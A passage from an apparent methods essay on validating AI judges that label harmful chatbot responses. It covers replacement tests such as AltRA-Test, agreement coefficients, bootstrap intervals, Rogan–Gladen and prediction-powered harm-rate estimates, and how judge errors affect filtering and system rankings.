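The many ties in the alt-test become a problem when harm is rare. Suppose three people label 100 responses and all flag the same five, while the judge flags nothing. Whichever person is left out, the judge loses on five responses and ties on 95, so it wins or ties on 95% of responses and the person does so on 100%. Even with the strictest suggested allowance, 0.10, each of the three p-values is about 0.012, below the 0.027 that the correction requires for all three tests to succeed. The judge therefore passes against all three people, although it missed every harmful response.

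Something similar happened in the experiments, where people rated the factual consistency of machine-written summaries and 89% of their ratings were the top score of 5. Mistral 7B, the model whose ratings were distributed most like people's, passed on consistency, although its ratings across the whole dataset had a correlation of only 0.12 with theirs. Calderon and colleagues see this partly as a strength, because a judge does better on the test if it uses the scale as people do. They also propose correcting for unbalanced labels by giving more weight to items with rare labels. If the five harmful responses had the same total weight as the 95 harmless ones, the judge that flags nothing would lose on half of the weighted sample and fail. Anyone using the alt-test on harm labels should apply such a correction.

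### Swapping one label for the judge's

The alt-test also requires enough labels from each identifiable person. Many datasets have thousands of annotators who label a few items each, or don't record who gave which label. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, developed a version for such data. (They state that the alt-test needs the same people to label every item. Its formulas do allow different people to label different items, but each person should have at least 30.) AltRA-Test needs three or more labels per item and ignores who gave them:

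1. Draw a random sample of items, with replacement, as large as the original set.
2. For each item, draw three human labels at random.
3. Make a copy of these labels and replace one of the three with the judge's label.
4. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the human labels and for the mixed ones.
5. Subtract the human alpha from the mixed alpha and add a margin equal to 10% of human disagreement, which is 0.1 × (1 − human alpha).

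The researchers repeat these steps several hundred times. The judge passes if the result is above zero in at least 95% of the repetitions.

If human alpha is 0.60, the margin is 0.04, so the mixed alpha has to stay above 0.56. In the example with the judge that never flags anything, human alpha is 1 and the margin is zero. Replacing one label in three with "not harmful" lowers alpha to about 0.48. The judge correctly fails AltRA-Test because alpha, unlike the alt-test's percentages, corrects for chance.

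The margin is more generous than 10% sounds. Three labels make three pairs, and two of them include the judge's label. If the judge uses each label as often as people do, then

mixed alpha = 1/3 × (human alpha) + 2/3 × (judge–human alpha)

where judge–human alpha is the average agreement between the judge and one person. The formula follows from a derivation in the paper, and it shows how well the judge must agree with people to pass, even before allowing for sampling error:

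| Human alpha | Margin | Mixed alpha must exceed | Judge–human alpha must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 | −0.035 |

In the last row, a judge that labels at random has a judge–human alpha of 0 and passes if the sample is large enough. By this formula, random labels can pass when human alpha is below about 0.13. In simulations with limited samples, Omar and colleagues found that a random judge never passed when human alpha was between 0.1 and 0.2. It passed in 6% to 12% of runs when human alpha was between 0.05 and 0.1, and in 62% to 92% when human alpha was below 0.05. They therefore advise against using the test unless human alpha is at least 0.2.

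That floor excludes random judges only narrowly. At a human alpha of 0.20, a judge can pass while agreeing with people less than half as well as people agree with one another. The floor is also a fixed cut-off, much lower than Krippendorff's. Comparing the judge with people therefore still requires a cut-off, because someone has to choose the floor and the margin.

Omar and colleagues did test the 10% margin. They simulated items with known correct labels and varied whether the judge was more or less accurate than the human annotators. With 200 items and a 10% margin, more accurate judges passed 98% of the time and less accurate ones about 1% of the time. The alt-test passed fewer of the more accurate judges when it wrongly passed less accurate ones at the same rate. The simulated annotators' errors were simpler than most real disagreements about harm.

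### Results for 18 models

Omar and colleagues then tested 18 models on 20 real datasets of text, images, audio and video, using 300 items from each. Not every model can process every format, which left 201 model-dataset pairs. With the default prompt, which had the model reason before answering, the judge passed in 71 pairs, or 35%. In 49 of those 71, the average mixed alpha was higher than the human alpha.

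The share rises to 47% if each model uses the prompt that worked best for it on each dataset. The paper's summary that models pass in about half of cases is based on this figure, but choosing the best prompt gives most judges four or five attempts at the same items. A team that tries several prompts should use some of its items to choose one and others to run the test.

Five of the 20 datasets, which contain 39 of the 201 pairs, have a human alpha below the recommended floor. Most of these cover preferences between generated images, videos or voices. Omar and colleagues include them for completeness, but a pass there only shows that the judge would not make already noisy labels much worse.

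One image dataset has known correct answers, which makes it possible to check whether accurate judges pass the test and inaccurate ones fail. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test works for labelling pictures of things like cats and lorries, but the same check can't be run on harm labels because they have no answer key.

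The researchers also report that about 100 items are often enough, based on judges that passed with 300 items and typically needed only a little over 100. In the simulations, a judge that was better than the annotators passed 88% of the time with 100 items and four possible labels. With yes/no labels, which many safety studies use, it passed only 82% of the time even with 200 items. A judge that fails on 100 yes/no labels may therefore be as good as the annotators but need a larger sample to pass.

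### Three datasets about safety

Three of the text datasets concern harmful language or unsafe conversations, and eleven models judged each of them.

In ConvAbuse, people rated abuse in conversations with chatbots on a five-level scale and agreed well, with an alpha of 0.72. The mixed alphas ranged from 0.41 to 0.73. The margin was only about 0.03, so a mixed alpha had to stay above 0.69. Six of the eleven judges fell below that, including GPT-5.6 Terra at 0.68. The two best judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, raised agreement slightly.

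On the Measuring Hate Speech dataset, which has three levels of severity, alpha among the human annotators was 0.53 and no judge passed with the default prompt. Its 7,912 annotators each labelled about six of the evaluated items, so the alt-test could not have been run on it.

On the DICES-350 chatbot conversations, human alpha was only 0.20. The mixed alphas ranged from 0.06 for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 0.22 for Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model. By the formula above, random labels would give about 0.07, a third of the human alpha, so Gemini 3.7 Flash agreed with the raters about as well as random labels would. It may still have put the conversations in a sensible order, because a judge whose threshold for harm is much higher or lower than the raters' also gets a low alpha.

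The test on DICES-350 may have been easier for the judge to pass because Omar and colleagues used all 123 raters, including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had removed for poor work. Careless labels normally lower human agreement, which widens the margin for the judge.

Only ConvAbuse has human labels consistent enough to support even tentative conclusions under Krippendorff's rule. Yet four models passed the test for replacing annotators on DICES-350, the dataset where people agreed least, when the best prompt was chosen for each model.

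### Passing means resembling the annotators

Neither test shows that a judge is right. In the earlier example of shared mistakes, people agreed with one another at 0.81, with a perfect judge at 0.70, and with a judge that repeated their mistakes at 0.90. AltRA-Test would require about 0.78, so the perfect judge would fail and the judge that repeated the mistakes would pass.

Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect errors the judge shares with people. They simulated a milder version of this problem, in which annotators who made a mistake tended to choose the same wrong label, and worse judges still passed only 2% of the time. But the simulated annotators made their mistakes on different items, so most labels on a typical item were still correct, and the result doesn't cover items that mislead everyone.

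A judge can also pass while ignoring a minority. In another simulation, the annotators formed two groups with different standards. A judge that followed the larger group usually passed, even if it was somewhat less consistent than the annotators. When the other group was much smaller, even a judge that followed it faithfully rarely passed. Calderon and colleagues point out that this matters for harmful language, where often only one annotator, frequently from an underrepresented group, notices that something is offensive.

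### Separate groups, and judges that agree too well

Omar and colleagues propose running the test within each group when every group's view matters, which requires at least three labels per item from each group tested. They tried this on DICES-350 with 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. Of the four models that had passed with all raters combined, only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only among Latino raters, while GPT-5.6 Luna failed among Latino raters and in two other groups.

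The researchers conclude that the overall test had hidden a mismatch with one group. But the three models may have failed because the Latino raters' labels were cleaner, not because these raters view safety differently. Latino raters agreed with one another more than any other group did (alpha 0.25), so the judges had to agree with them more closely to pass. Latino raters were also the only racial or ethnic group from which Aroyo and colleagues had removed nobody. All the failures were narrow, and with 13 groups a judge has 13 chances to fail by bad luck.

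The passes in other groups are weaker evidence than they seem because eight of the 13 groups had a human alpha below the recommended 0.2. Among White raters it was 0.14, so a judge–human alpha just above 0.01 could pass with a large sample.

A second variant, the equivalence version, also rejects judges that agree with people too well. It requires the mixed alpha to be neither much lower nor much higher than the human alpha. The upper limit matters when a study is about the range of human opinion, because a judge that always gives the most popular label makes people look more united than they are. This version requires far more data. In simulations with a slightly wider margin of 12.5%, a judge exactly as accurate as the people passed only 7% of the time with 100 items and 52% with 300. A failure is also hard to interpret, because it may mean the judge was better than the people.

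### One average for seven criteria

In the psychosis study, two people and three AI judges applied seven yes/no criteria to 64 replies, which four chatbots wrote to 16 messages adapted from clinical case descriptions. The judges' overall kappas with the human consensus average 0.66, but the kappas for single criteria range from 0.34 to 1.00.

The best result was for whether a reply failed to suggest professional help. Gemini matched the human consensus perfectly, and a majority vote of the three judges reached a kappa of 0.97. The researchers consider this suggestion arguably the most important part of a safe reply, and it is also the easiest to check. The majority vote's worst result was 0.34, for whether a reply encouraged or embellished a delusion. For example, one user believed that hostile forces wanted to steal their powers, and the chatbot advised them to create a protective barrier.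 Someone who wants to find replies like this would learn little from the majority vote's overall kappa of 0.74.

Gemini's kappa of 0.75 with the consensus isn't directly comparable to the raters' kappa of 0.80 with each other. When the two raters disagreed, they settled on one of their two answers, so each disagreement counts against only one of them. Their average kappa with the consensus would therefore be about 0.90. That figure is inflated because the consensus came from their own votes, but 0.80 is still too low a benchmark. Neither replacement test is reliable here, because AltRA-Test needs at least three labels per item and the alt-test has no group consensus with only two raters.

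How researchers combine criteria can also create agreement that isn't there. In this invented example, a person and a judge apply two criteria to 100 replies each:

| | Both: yes | Only the person | Only the judge | Both: no | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| Criterion 2 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 81 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| Pooled | 82 | 18 | 18 | 82 | 0.82 | 0.64 |

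On each criterion, the judge does no better than chance. Pooling the labels across criteria raises kappa to 0.64, or "substantial" agreement, because the judge marks "yes" more often for the criterion that usually applies, which any judge could do without reading the replies.

Averaging the separate kappas correctly gives 0 here. But an average can still hide low agreement on one criterion when agreement on the others is high, and it weights trivial and vital criteria equally. Researchers should publish a score for every criterion and decide in advance which ones the judge must pass. Calderon and colleagues likewise recommend testing each aspect or domain separately. Five domains and three annotators make 15 comparisons, and the correction for multiple tests should cover all of them.

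### Intervals from whole items

Scores for single criteria come from small samples. If about half of the answers were "yes", a kappa of 0.34 on 64 independent replies would have a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.11 to 0.57, which includes values labelled "slight", "fair" and "moderate" agreement. The interval would usually be wider if one answer were rare.

The bootstrap is a common way to calculate an interval. The researcher draws a new sample of the same size from the original items, with replacement, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher then calculates the score on the new sample, repeats both steps a few thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores. AltRA-Test does the same, but uses the lowest 5% to decide whether the judge passes.

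Each draw has to take a whole item with all its labels, because labels on the same item are related. A confusing reply, for example, may cause disagreement on several criteria at once. The psychosis study has 448 judgments per rater, but these cover only 64 replies to 16 messages. If all the disagreements about a message occurred together, the study would effectively have 16 independent observations, and an interval based on 448 would be about five times too narrow. It is safest to draw whole messages, each with all four replies and seven criteria. The researchers ran every judge with 25 random seeds, which shows how much a judge varies between runs but adds no new messages.

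To compare two judges, a researcher should use the same draws for both and calculate an interval for the difference between their scores. Items that are difficult for one judge are often difficult for the other, so this method is more precise than checking whether two separate intervals overlap. The psychosis study reports that Gemini alone (0.75) slightly outperformed the majority vote (0.74). With 448 judgments, a difference of 0.01 in kappa amounts to about two answers.

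The bootstrap can't make up for a lack of harmful items. If two annotators each flag two responses out of 100 and agree on one, only three responses have any flag. Nearly 5% of the bootstrap samples will contain none of the three, which leaves kappa undefined. Others will contain the response both annotators flagged but neither of the other two, which gives a kappa of 1. The interval can then run from below zero to 1, and that width is accurate because three flagged responses are too few to estimate kappa precisely.

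## What the judge is used for: filtering, estimating a harm rate, ranking systems

A judge that passes a replacement test labels about as people do, but whether that is good enough depends on what the labels are for. The judge from the section on rare harm catches 80% of harmful responses, clears 95% of harmless ones and has a kappa of 0.36 when 2% of responses are harmful. A judge with that kappa could be a useful filter or a useless one, and the kappa gives almost no information about whether the judge can rank two systems correctly.

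### Filtering and the cost of mistakes

On 10,000 responses, of which 200 are harmful, this judge flags 650, or 6.5%, and only a quarter of the flags are right. Here it is as judge 1, next to two others and to having no filter at all. The last three rows add up the cost of all mistakes, counting each false alarm as 1 and each missed harmful response as 1, 10 or 100:

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | No filter |
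|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, caught | 160 | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| Harmful, missed | 40 | 150 | 100 | 200 |
| False alarms | 490 | 25 | 50 | 0 |
| Kappa | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| Cost if a miss counts as 1 | 530 | 175 | 150 | 200 |
| Cost if a miss counts as 10 | 890 | 1,525 | 1,050 | 2,000 |
| Cost if a miss counts as 100 | 4,490 | 15,025 | 10,050 | 20,000 |

Judges 1 and 2 have the same kappa, but judge 1 is better if a miss is more than about 4.2 times as bad as a false alarm, and judge 2 is better otherwise. Judge 3 has a much higher kappa than judge 1 but is a worse filter if a miss is more than about 7.3 times as bad as a false alarm. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, using judge 1 is worse than using no filter.

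How much harm a false alarm does depends on what happens after a flag. If the system blocks flagged responses, 490 users lose a harmless answer. If a person reviews the 650 flagged responses at one a minute, the work takes about 11 hours, and the reviewer finds a harmful response roughly every four minutes, compared with every 50 minutes when reading at random. Judge 1 could therefore be poor at blocking responses automatically but very good at selecting them for review. Reviewers can correct the false alarms, but they don't see the 40 harmful responses the judge missed, so a judge that works ahead of human reviewers should flag more readily than one that blocks on its own.

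Some judges give a probability of harm instead of a verdict. If the probabilities are accurate and a miss is C times as bad as a false alarm, the filter minimizes the total harm from mistakes by flagging every response with a probability above 1/(1 + C). This threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad and about 9% if a miss is ten times as bad. C can't be calculated from agreement scores because it depends on what the harmful responses would do to people.

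### Correcting a harm rate

A team that only wants to know how many responses are harmful can tolerate many mistakes on single responses, as long as it knows how often the judge makes them. If h is the true harm rate, this judge flags 0.80 × h of all responses correctly and 0.05 × (1 − h) by mistake, for a total of 0.05 + 0.75h. Solving for h gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

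harm rate = (flag rate + clearing rate − 1) / (catch rate + clearing rate − 1)

The catch rate (sensitivity) is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and the clearing rate (specificity) is the share of harmless ones that it passes. For a flag rate of 6.5%, the formula gives the correct harm rate, (0.065 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.015/0.75 = 2%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the uncorrected flag rate is too high when the thing being counted is rare and too low when it is common. For this judge, false flags and missed harms cancel out when exactly 20% of responses are harmful. Below that, the uncorrected rate overstates harm, by a factor of more than three in the example.

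The correction requires the judge to do better than chance, because otherwise the denominator is zero or negative. It also requires the human labels used to measure the judge to be right. If two people have different thresholds for harm, as in the Wi-Fi study, a rate corrected with one person's labels estimates only how much that person would flag. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) names disagreement about safety labels as an open problem for methods of this kind.

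The judge's error rates must also be the same on the new responses as on the labelled ones. The estimate is very sensitive to this when harm is rare. If the new responses contain more borderline material and the judge clears only 93% of the harmless ones, two points fewer than before, it will flag 8.5% of all the new responses. The formula will then give a harm rate of 4.6%, more than double the estimate without that change.

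The evidence for a judge's error rates can be thin. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether 65,704 pairs drawn from different reviews of scientific papers were similar. The researchers measured its errors on 164 pairs, and it correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. Three mistakes in 94 is a false-alarm rate of 3.2%, with a 95% interval from about 0.7% to 9%. If the judge had called 5% of pairs similar, the corrected rate would be about 2%, but a false-alarm rate of 5% or more, which is within the interval, would make it zero or negative. The researchers include this uncertainty in their intervals by resampling the error rates. They also state that the correction assumes constant error rates over all 65,704 pairs, an assumption that the intervals cannot be used to test.

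The true failure rate is harder to estimate when the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that carry out transactions, includes a batch for which the judge reported a failure rate of 0%. The paper concludes that nobody can bound the true rate in such a batch without human labels. If the judge were known to catch 20% of failures, the zero would help bound the rate, because a failure rate above 1.5% would produce at least one flag in 1,000 responses more than 95% of the time. But the judge may be unable to detect the kind of failure in that batch, in which case its catch rate there is zero and the true rate could be anything. The paper's measured catch rate of about 20% is also the share of failure types caught, while the formula needs the share of individual failing turns caught. The paper therefore calls its estimate that true rates may be three to six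 times the reported ones an illustration.

### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The corrected rate contains sampling error from the responses that the judge labelled and from the human labels used to measure the judge. Lee and colleagues give this formula for its variance, written here for harm:

variance = [f(1 − f)/n + (1 − h)² × s(1 − s)/m₀ + h² × c(1 − c)/m₁] / (c + s − 1)²

Here f is the flag rate on n responses, h is the corrected harm rate, s is the clearing rate measured on m₀ harmless responses, and c is the catch rate measured on m₁ harmful ones. The team can shrink the first term by having the judge label more responses, but can shrink the other two only by collecting more human labels.

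Suppose people label a random 1,000 responses and the judge labels those and another 10,000. At a harm rate of 2%, people find about 20 harmful responses. The corrected rate has a standard error of 1.0 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 0% to 4%. The 1,000 human labels alone would give an estimate of 2% with a standard error of only 0.44 points, so using the judge makes the estimate less precise.

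This happens because the Rogan–Gladen formula uses the human labels only to measure the judge and ignores the harm rate that people found in the sample. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from that harm rate and uses the judge to adjust it:

harm rate = human rate + λ × (judge's flag rate on the large set − judge's flag rate on the human-labelled set)

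If people find harm in 2.4% of their 1,000 responses, and the judge flags 7.2% of those but only 6.5% of the other 10,000, the human sample probably contained slightly more harm than usual. With λ = 0.22, the best value for this judge, the estimate becomes 2.4 − 0.22 × 0.7 = 2.2%. The original method set λ to 1, and a later version called PPI++ chooses it to make the variance as small as possible. The table compares the methods by standard error in percentage points:

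| Method | 2% harmful | 30% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 human labels alone | 0.44 | 1.45 |
| Rogan–Gladen, error rates estimated | 1.00 | 1.34 |
| Rogan–Gladen, error rates known exactly | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 0.76 | 1.07 |
| Prediction-powered, best λ | 0.40 | 0.98 |

With the best λ and a big enough large set, the judge's labels reduce the variance by a fraction equal to phi squared, so for this purpose an agreement coefficient does measure how useful the judge is. At 2% harm, phi is 0.43 and phi squared is 0.18, so the judge helps as much as adding about 200 human labels to the 1,000. At 30% harm, phi squared is 0.59, and the 1,000 labels combined with the judge's give the same precision as about 2,200 human labels alone.

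*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) likewise finds PPI++ more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction for yes/no labels. But Lee and colleagues stress that the older method has the advantage of working even when the share of harm in the human-labelled responses differs from the real share. Suppose a team labels 500 harmful and 500 harmless responses, and the judge flags 42.5% of them and 6.5% of the real traffic. Rogan–Gladen still gives 2%, while the prediction-powered formula with λ = 1 gives 50 + 6.5 − 42.5 = 14%. Prediction-powered inference therefore needs the labelled responses to be a random sample of the same traffic, or weights that correct for the difference.

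Lee and colleagues also work out how to divide the human labels between harmful and harmless responses. For the judge in the example, the best split is about 27 harmless responses for each harmful one, because when only 2% of responses are harmful, a small error in the estimated false-alarm rate affects the other 98%. Someone choosing a filter instead needs many harmful responses, to measure how much harm the judge misses.

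### Testing whether harm is below a limit

Some teams only want to show that the harm rate is below a limit. Feng and colleagues turn the correction into a statistical test for this. They convert the limit into a flag rate, subtract a margin for uncertainty in both the model's flag rate and the judge's error rates, and certify the model if its flag rate is below the result. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) treats this method and the Rogan–Gladen correction as the same estimator.

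If the limit is 4%, the same judge would flag a model at that limit 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 8% of the time. With the same 1,000 human labels, the margin is about 1.3 points, so a model's flag rate must be below 6.7% to pass. A model with a true harm rate of 2% has an expected flag rate of 6.5%, so it would pass only about 59% of the time. It would pass a test on the 1,000 human labels alone about 98% of the time.

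Feng and colleagues derive the condition under which the judge helps. If the limit is close to the true rate and the judge labels a very large set, it is

(catch rate − false-alarm rate)² > [h × c(1 − c) + (1 − h) × s(1 − s)] / [h(1 − h)]

When 2% of responses are harmful, the left side is 0.56 for this judge and the right side is 2.54, so human labels alone are better. The judge helps only when between about 12.5% and 67% of responses are harmful. To help at 2% while still catching 80% of harmful responses, it would have to correctly label about 99.1% of harmless responses as harmless, instead of 95%.

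The published experiments mostly look more favourable. Feng and colleagues simulated a limit of 25% with 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels, and tested real judges on toxic comments, hate speech and answers from the *PKU-SafeRLHF* family of datasets. Their test beat human labels alone when the judge was good, but prediction-powered inference usually beat their test. They defend their test because it shows what kind of errors the judge makes. A test given the exact error rates did better than both methods, and they call this difference the oracle gap.

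The researchers also describe the test as strictly limiting the chance of certifying an unsafe model, for example to 5%. But their theorem adds a remainder to the 5% that shrinks only with the square root of the number of labelled responses of each kind. With 20 harmful responses, the remainder could be large. They acknowledge that their approximations may fail for rare events and suggest using exact intervals then.

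### Ranking systems

Developers often only need to know which of two systems is safer. Suppose system A gives harmful responses 4% of the time and system B 8% of the time. The judge flags 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 8.0% of A's responses and 11.0% of B's. Both rates are too high, but the order is right. If the judge's error rates are the same for both systems, the gap between the flag rates is the true gap multiplied by 0.75 (the catch rate plus the clearing rate minus 1), so it is smaller than the true gap but in the same direction.

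Now suppose the judge clears only 90% of A's harmless responses, perhaps because A explains at length why a request is dangerous and the judge reacts to the vocabulary. The flag rate for A becomes 0.80 × 0.04 + 0.10 × 0.96 = 12.8%, and A looks worse than B. The order flips when the clearing rate for A is below 91.9%, just over three points below the rate for B.

The table adds a very poor judge that makes the same mistakes on both systems. Kappa is for the two systems' responses combined, in equal numbers:

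| Judge | Kappa | Flag rate for A (true rate 4%) | Flag rate for B (true rate 8%) | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, clears 95% | 0.59 | 8.0% | 11.0% | Right |
| The same, but clears only 90% for A | 0.50 | 12.8% | 11.0% | Wrong |
| Catches 30%, clears 80% | 0.05 | 20.4% | 20.8% | Right |

The judge with a kappa of 0.05 is nearly useless as a filter, but it will rank the systems correctly if it labels enough responses. It needs about 82,000 responses from each system for the gap between them to be twice its standard error, compared with about 760 for the first judge and 280 for a perfect one. The judge with a kappa of 0.50 will rank the systems wrongly however many responses it labels, and a larger sample will only make the wrong order look more certain. Errors that differ between systems therefore distort a ranking more than a larger number of errors spread evenly across them.

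### Correcting a comparison

The Rogan–Gladen formula can still leave the ranking wrong if a team measures the judge's errors on system B and uses them for both systems. The corrected rates are then (12.8 − 5) / 0.75 = 10.4% for A and 8% for B, so A still looks worse than B, and the false gap has grown from 1.8 to 2.4 points. Using A's own clearing rate gives (12.8 − 10) / 0.70 = 4%, the correct rate for A.

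Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studies this shortcut, which he calls shared calibration. The correction divides by a quantity called Youden's J, so any mismatch between the systems is multiplied by 1/J. In one of his simulations, the shared correction produced a larger error than no correction once the two systems' J values were far enough apart.

He also tested it on exam questions, where the judges decided whether answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B were correct:

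| Subject | Judge | J for Gemma's answers | J for Qwen's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Maths | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both judges were much worse at checking Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and for Mistral Large the correction for Gemma would multiply errors by about 11. Biology was the subject where shared calibration failed badly, and Fiedler reports a case in which it led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was more accurate. Even in maths, where the J values were closer, Mistral Large's uncorrected labels put the difference in accuracy at −4.6 points when the true difference was +0.3.

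Fiedler sensibly recommends reporting J for each system and the gap between them, and notes that a gap near zero is necessary but not sufficient. For example, if the judge catches 85% of A's harmful responses and clears 90% of its harmless ones, J is 0.75 for both systems, but A's flag rate is 13.0% and the order is still wrong. Fiedler's simulations couldn't show this failure because they set the catch rate and the clearing rate equal. Publishing both rates for every system is safer.

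Checking them takes a lot of human work. To detect a drop in the clearing rate from 95% to 91.9%, where the order flips, people would have to label about 500 harmless responses from each system. They could rank the systems themselves by labeling 280 responses from each. For a single comparison between two systems, a judge that needs this check therefore saves no labeling. It saves work when a team will reuse it for many later comparisons of the same systems, and Fiedler makes a similar point about shared calibration.

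### Why averages are more reliable than single labels

The very poor judge gets the order right because random mistakes cancel out when a researcher averages over many responses. In 1910, the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown independently published a formula for this. If a single label has reliability r, meaning that a share r of the variation in labels reflects real differences, then the average of k labels has reliability

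R = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

| Labels averaged | r = 0.05 | r = 0.20 | r = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Averaging k labels does not change the real difference, which is the same in every label. It does divide the variance of the random part by k, because that part varies from label to label.

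The formula applies to several people labelling one response and to one judge labelling many responses from one system. In the second case, differences between systems are the signal, and everything else, including how provocative each prompt is, counts as noise. A single label is very weak evidence of which system is safer, but a thousand together can be strong evidence. A filter can't pool labels across responses, because it has to decide about each one separately.

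### Stable rankings in practice

*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) shows the difference between agreement on responses and agreement on systems. Three AI judges (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) scored eleven models' responses to 901 socially sensitive prompts for bias, fairness, ethics and epistemic reliability (roughly, whether a response's claims can be trusted). Within each model's responses, the average Kendall's tau between two judges ranged from 0.46 to 0.70, depending on the pair of judges and the type of harm.

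The researchers then ranked the eleven models by their average risk on the worst 5% of prompts. Leaving out GPT-5.1 as a judge didn't change the ranking, and leaving out either of the other judges gave a tau of 0.89 with the original ranking. Eleven models make 55 pairs, so a tau of 0.89 means the two models switched order in three pairs.

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts something like this. Differences between models explained 13.9% of the variation in risk scores, and averaging 901 scores that each have a reliability of 0.139 gives an average with a reliability of 0.99. The published ranking is less certain because it uses only about 45 prompts per model, and the researchers could not statistically distinguish the two models in about a fifth of the pairs. The models were also easy to rank because their average risk scores varied widely, from 0.16 to 2.15.

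The stability test is easier to pass than it looks, because it compares a ranking by three judges with a ranking by two of the same three. Comparing rankings by single judges would have been a harder test.

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five small models on harmful questions, with or without documents from Wikipedia. Three safety classifiers, LlamaGuard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard, judged the responses. Kappa was 0.66 between LlamaGuard and WildGuard, and 0.47 and 0.48 for the other two pairs. The researchers report that the trends across models and conditions were nevertheless generally consistent. The overall flag rates were also fairly close, at 14%, 17% and 20%.

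The flag rates for single types of harm were not close at all:

| Type of harm | LlamaGuard | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Assault | 8.2% | 26.0% | 23.0% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |

ShieldGemma checks for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material, which probably explains why it flagged almost no fraud. Across all 20 types of harm, the published rates give a Spearman correlation of 0.59 between LlamaGuard and WildGuard but only about 0.14 between LlamaGuard and ShieldGemma. LlamaGuard and ShieldGemma would therefore produce almost unrelated rankings of the harms these models are most prone to.

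The rankings of models could stay similar because every model faced the same questions, so ShieldGemma's failure to flag fraud affected them all. That failure would matter much more if one model were weak on fraud and another on weapons. LlamaGuard might then rate them equally unsafe, while ShieldGemma flagged only the model that was weak on weapons.

The classic evidence for stable rankings comes from human assessors. *Building a Question Answering Test Collection*, by Voorhees and Tice, describes TREC-8, a large evaluation of question-answering systems by the US standards institute NIST. Several assessors judged the answers, and the organisers made many alternative answer keys from their judgments. For each question, a key used the judgments of one assessor. The system rankings under different keys had an average tau of 0.96, which for 41 systems means that about 15 of the 820 pairs of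 systems changed order. A simple program that compared each answer's words with a human-written answer produced a ranking with a tau of 0.92 against the human ranking.

This is reassuring about ordinary differences of opinion. But the assessors judged factual answers, which leave less room for disagreement than harm does, and they had no reason to favour one system over another. An AI judge may favour a system that comes from the same developer or was trained on similar data.

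### When judges share a bias

If a ranking stays the same across judges, the choice of judge matters little, but the ranking may still be wrong. For example, if three judges all correctly label 90% of system A's harmless responses as harmless and 95% of B's, they can all rank A as less safe even if it isn't, and leaving out any one judge won't change that ranking.

Two of the judges in *SHARP* scored their own responses as well as the others', and one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came first by a wide margin. Its own scores can't have raised its rank much, because leaving out the Claude judge reversed only three pairs in the ranking, so Claude could have dropped no lower than fourth. The other judges might still prefer a similar style. The study has no human labels to rule this out, and Abhishek and colleagues say their scores depend on the choice of judges.

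Averaging doesn't remove a shared bias either. Suppose 20% of the variation in labels comes from real differences between systems, 10% from the judges' bias for or against particular systems, and 70% from random error. With 1,000 labels per system, the random part nearly disappears. A second run with the same judges, or with others that share the bias, would produce almost the same averages, with a reliability of 0.998. But a third of the variation in those averages would still come from bias, and their correlation with the true harm rates would be 0.82, even with a million labels per system.
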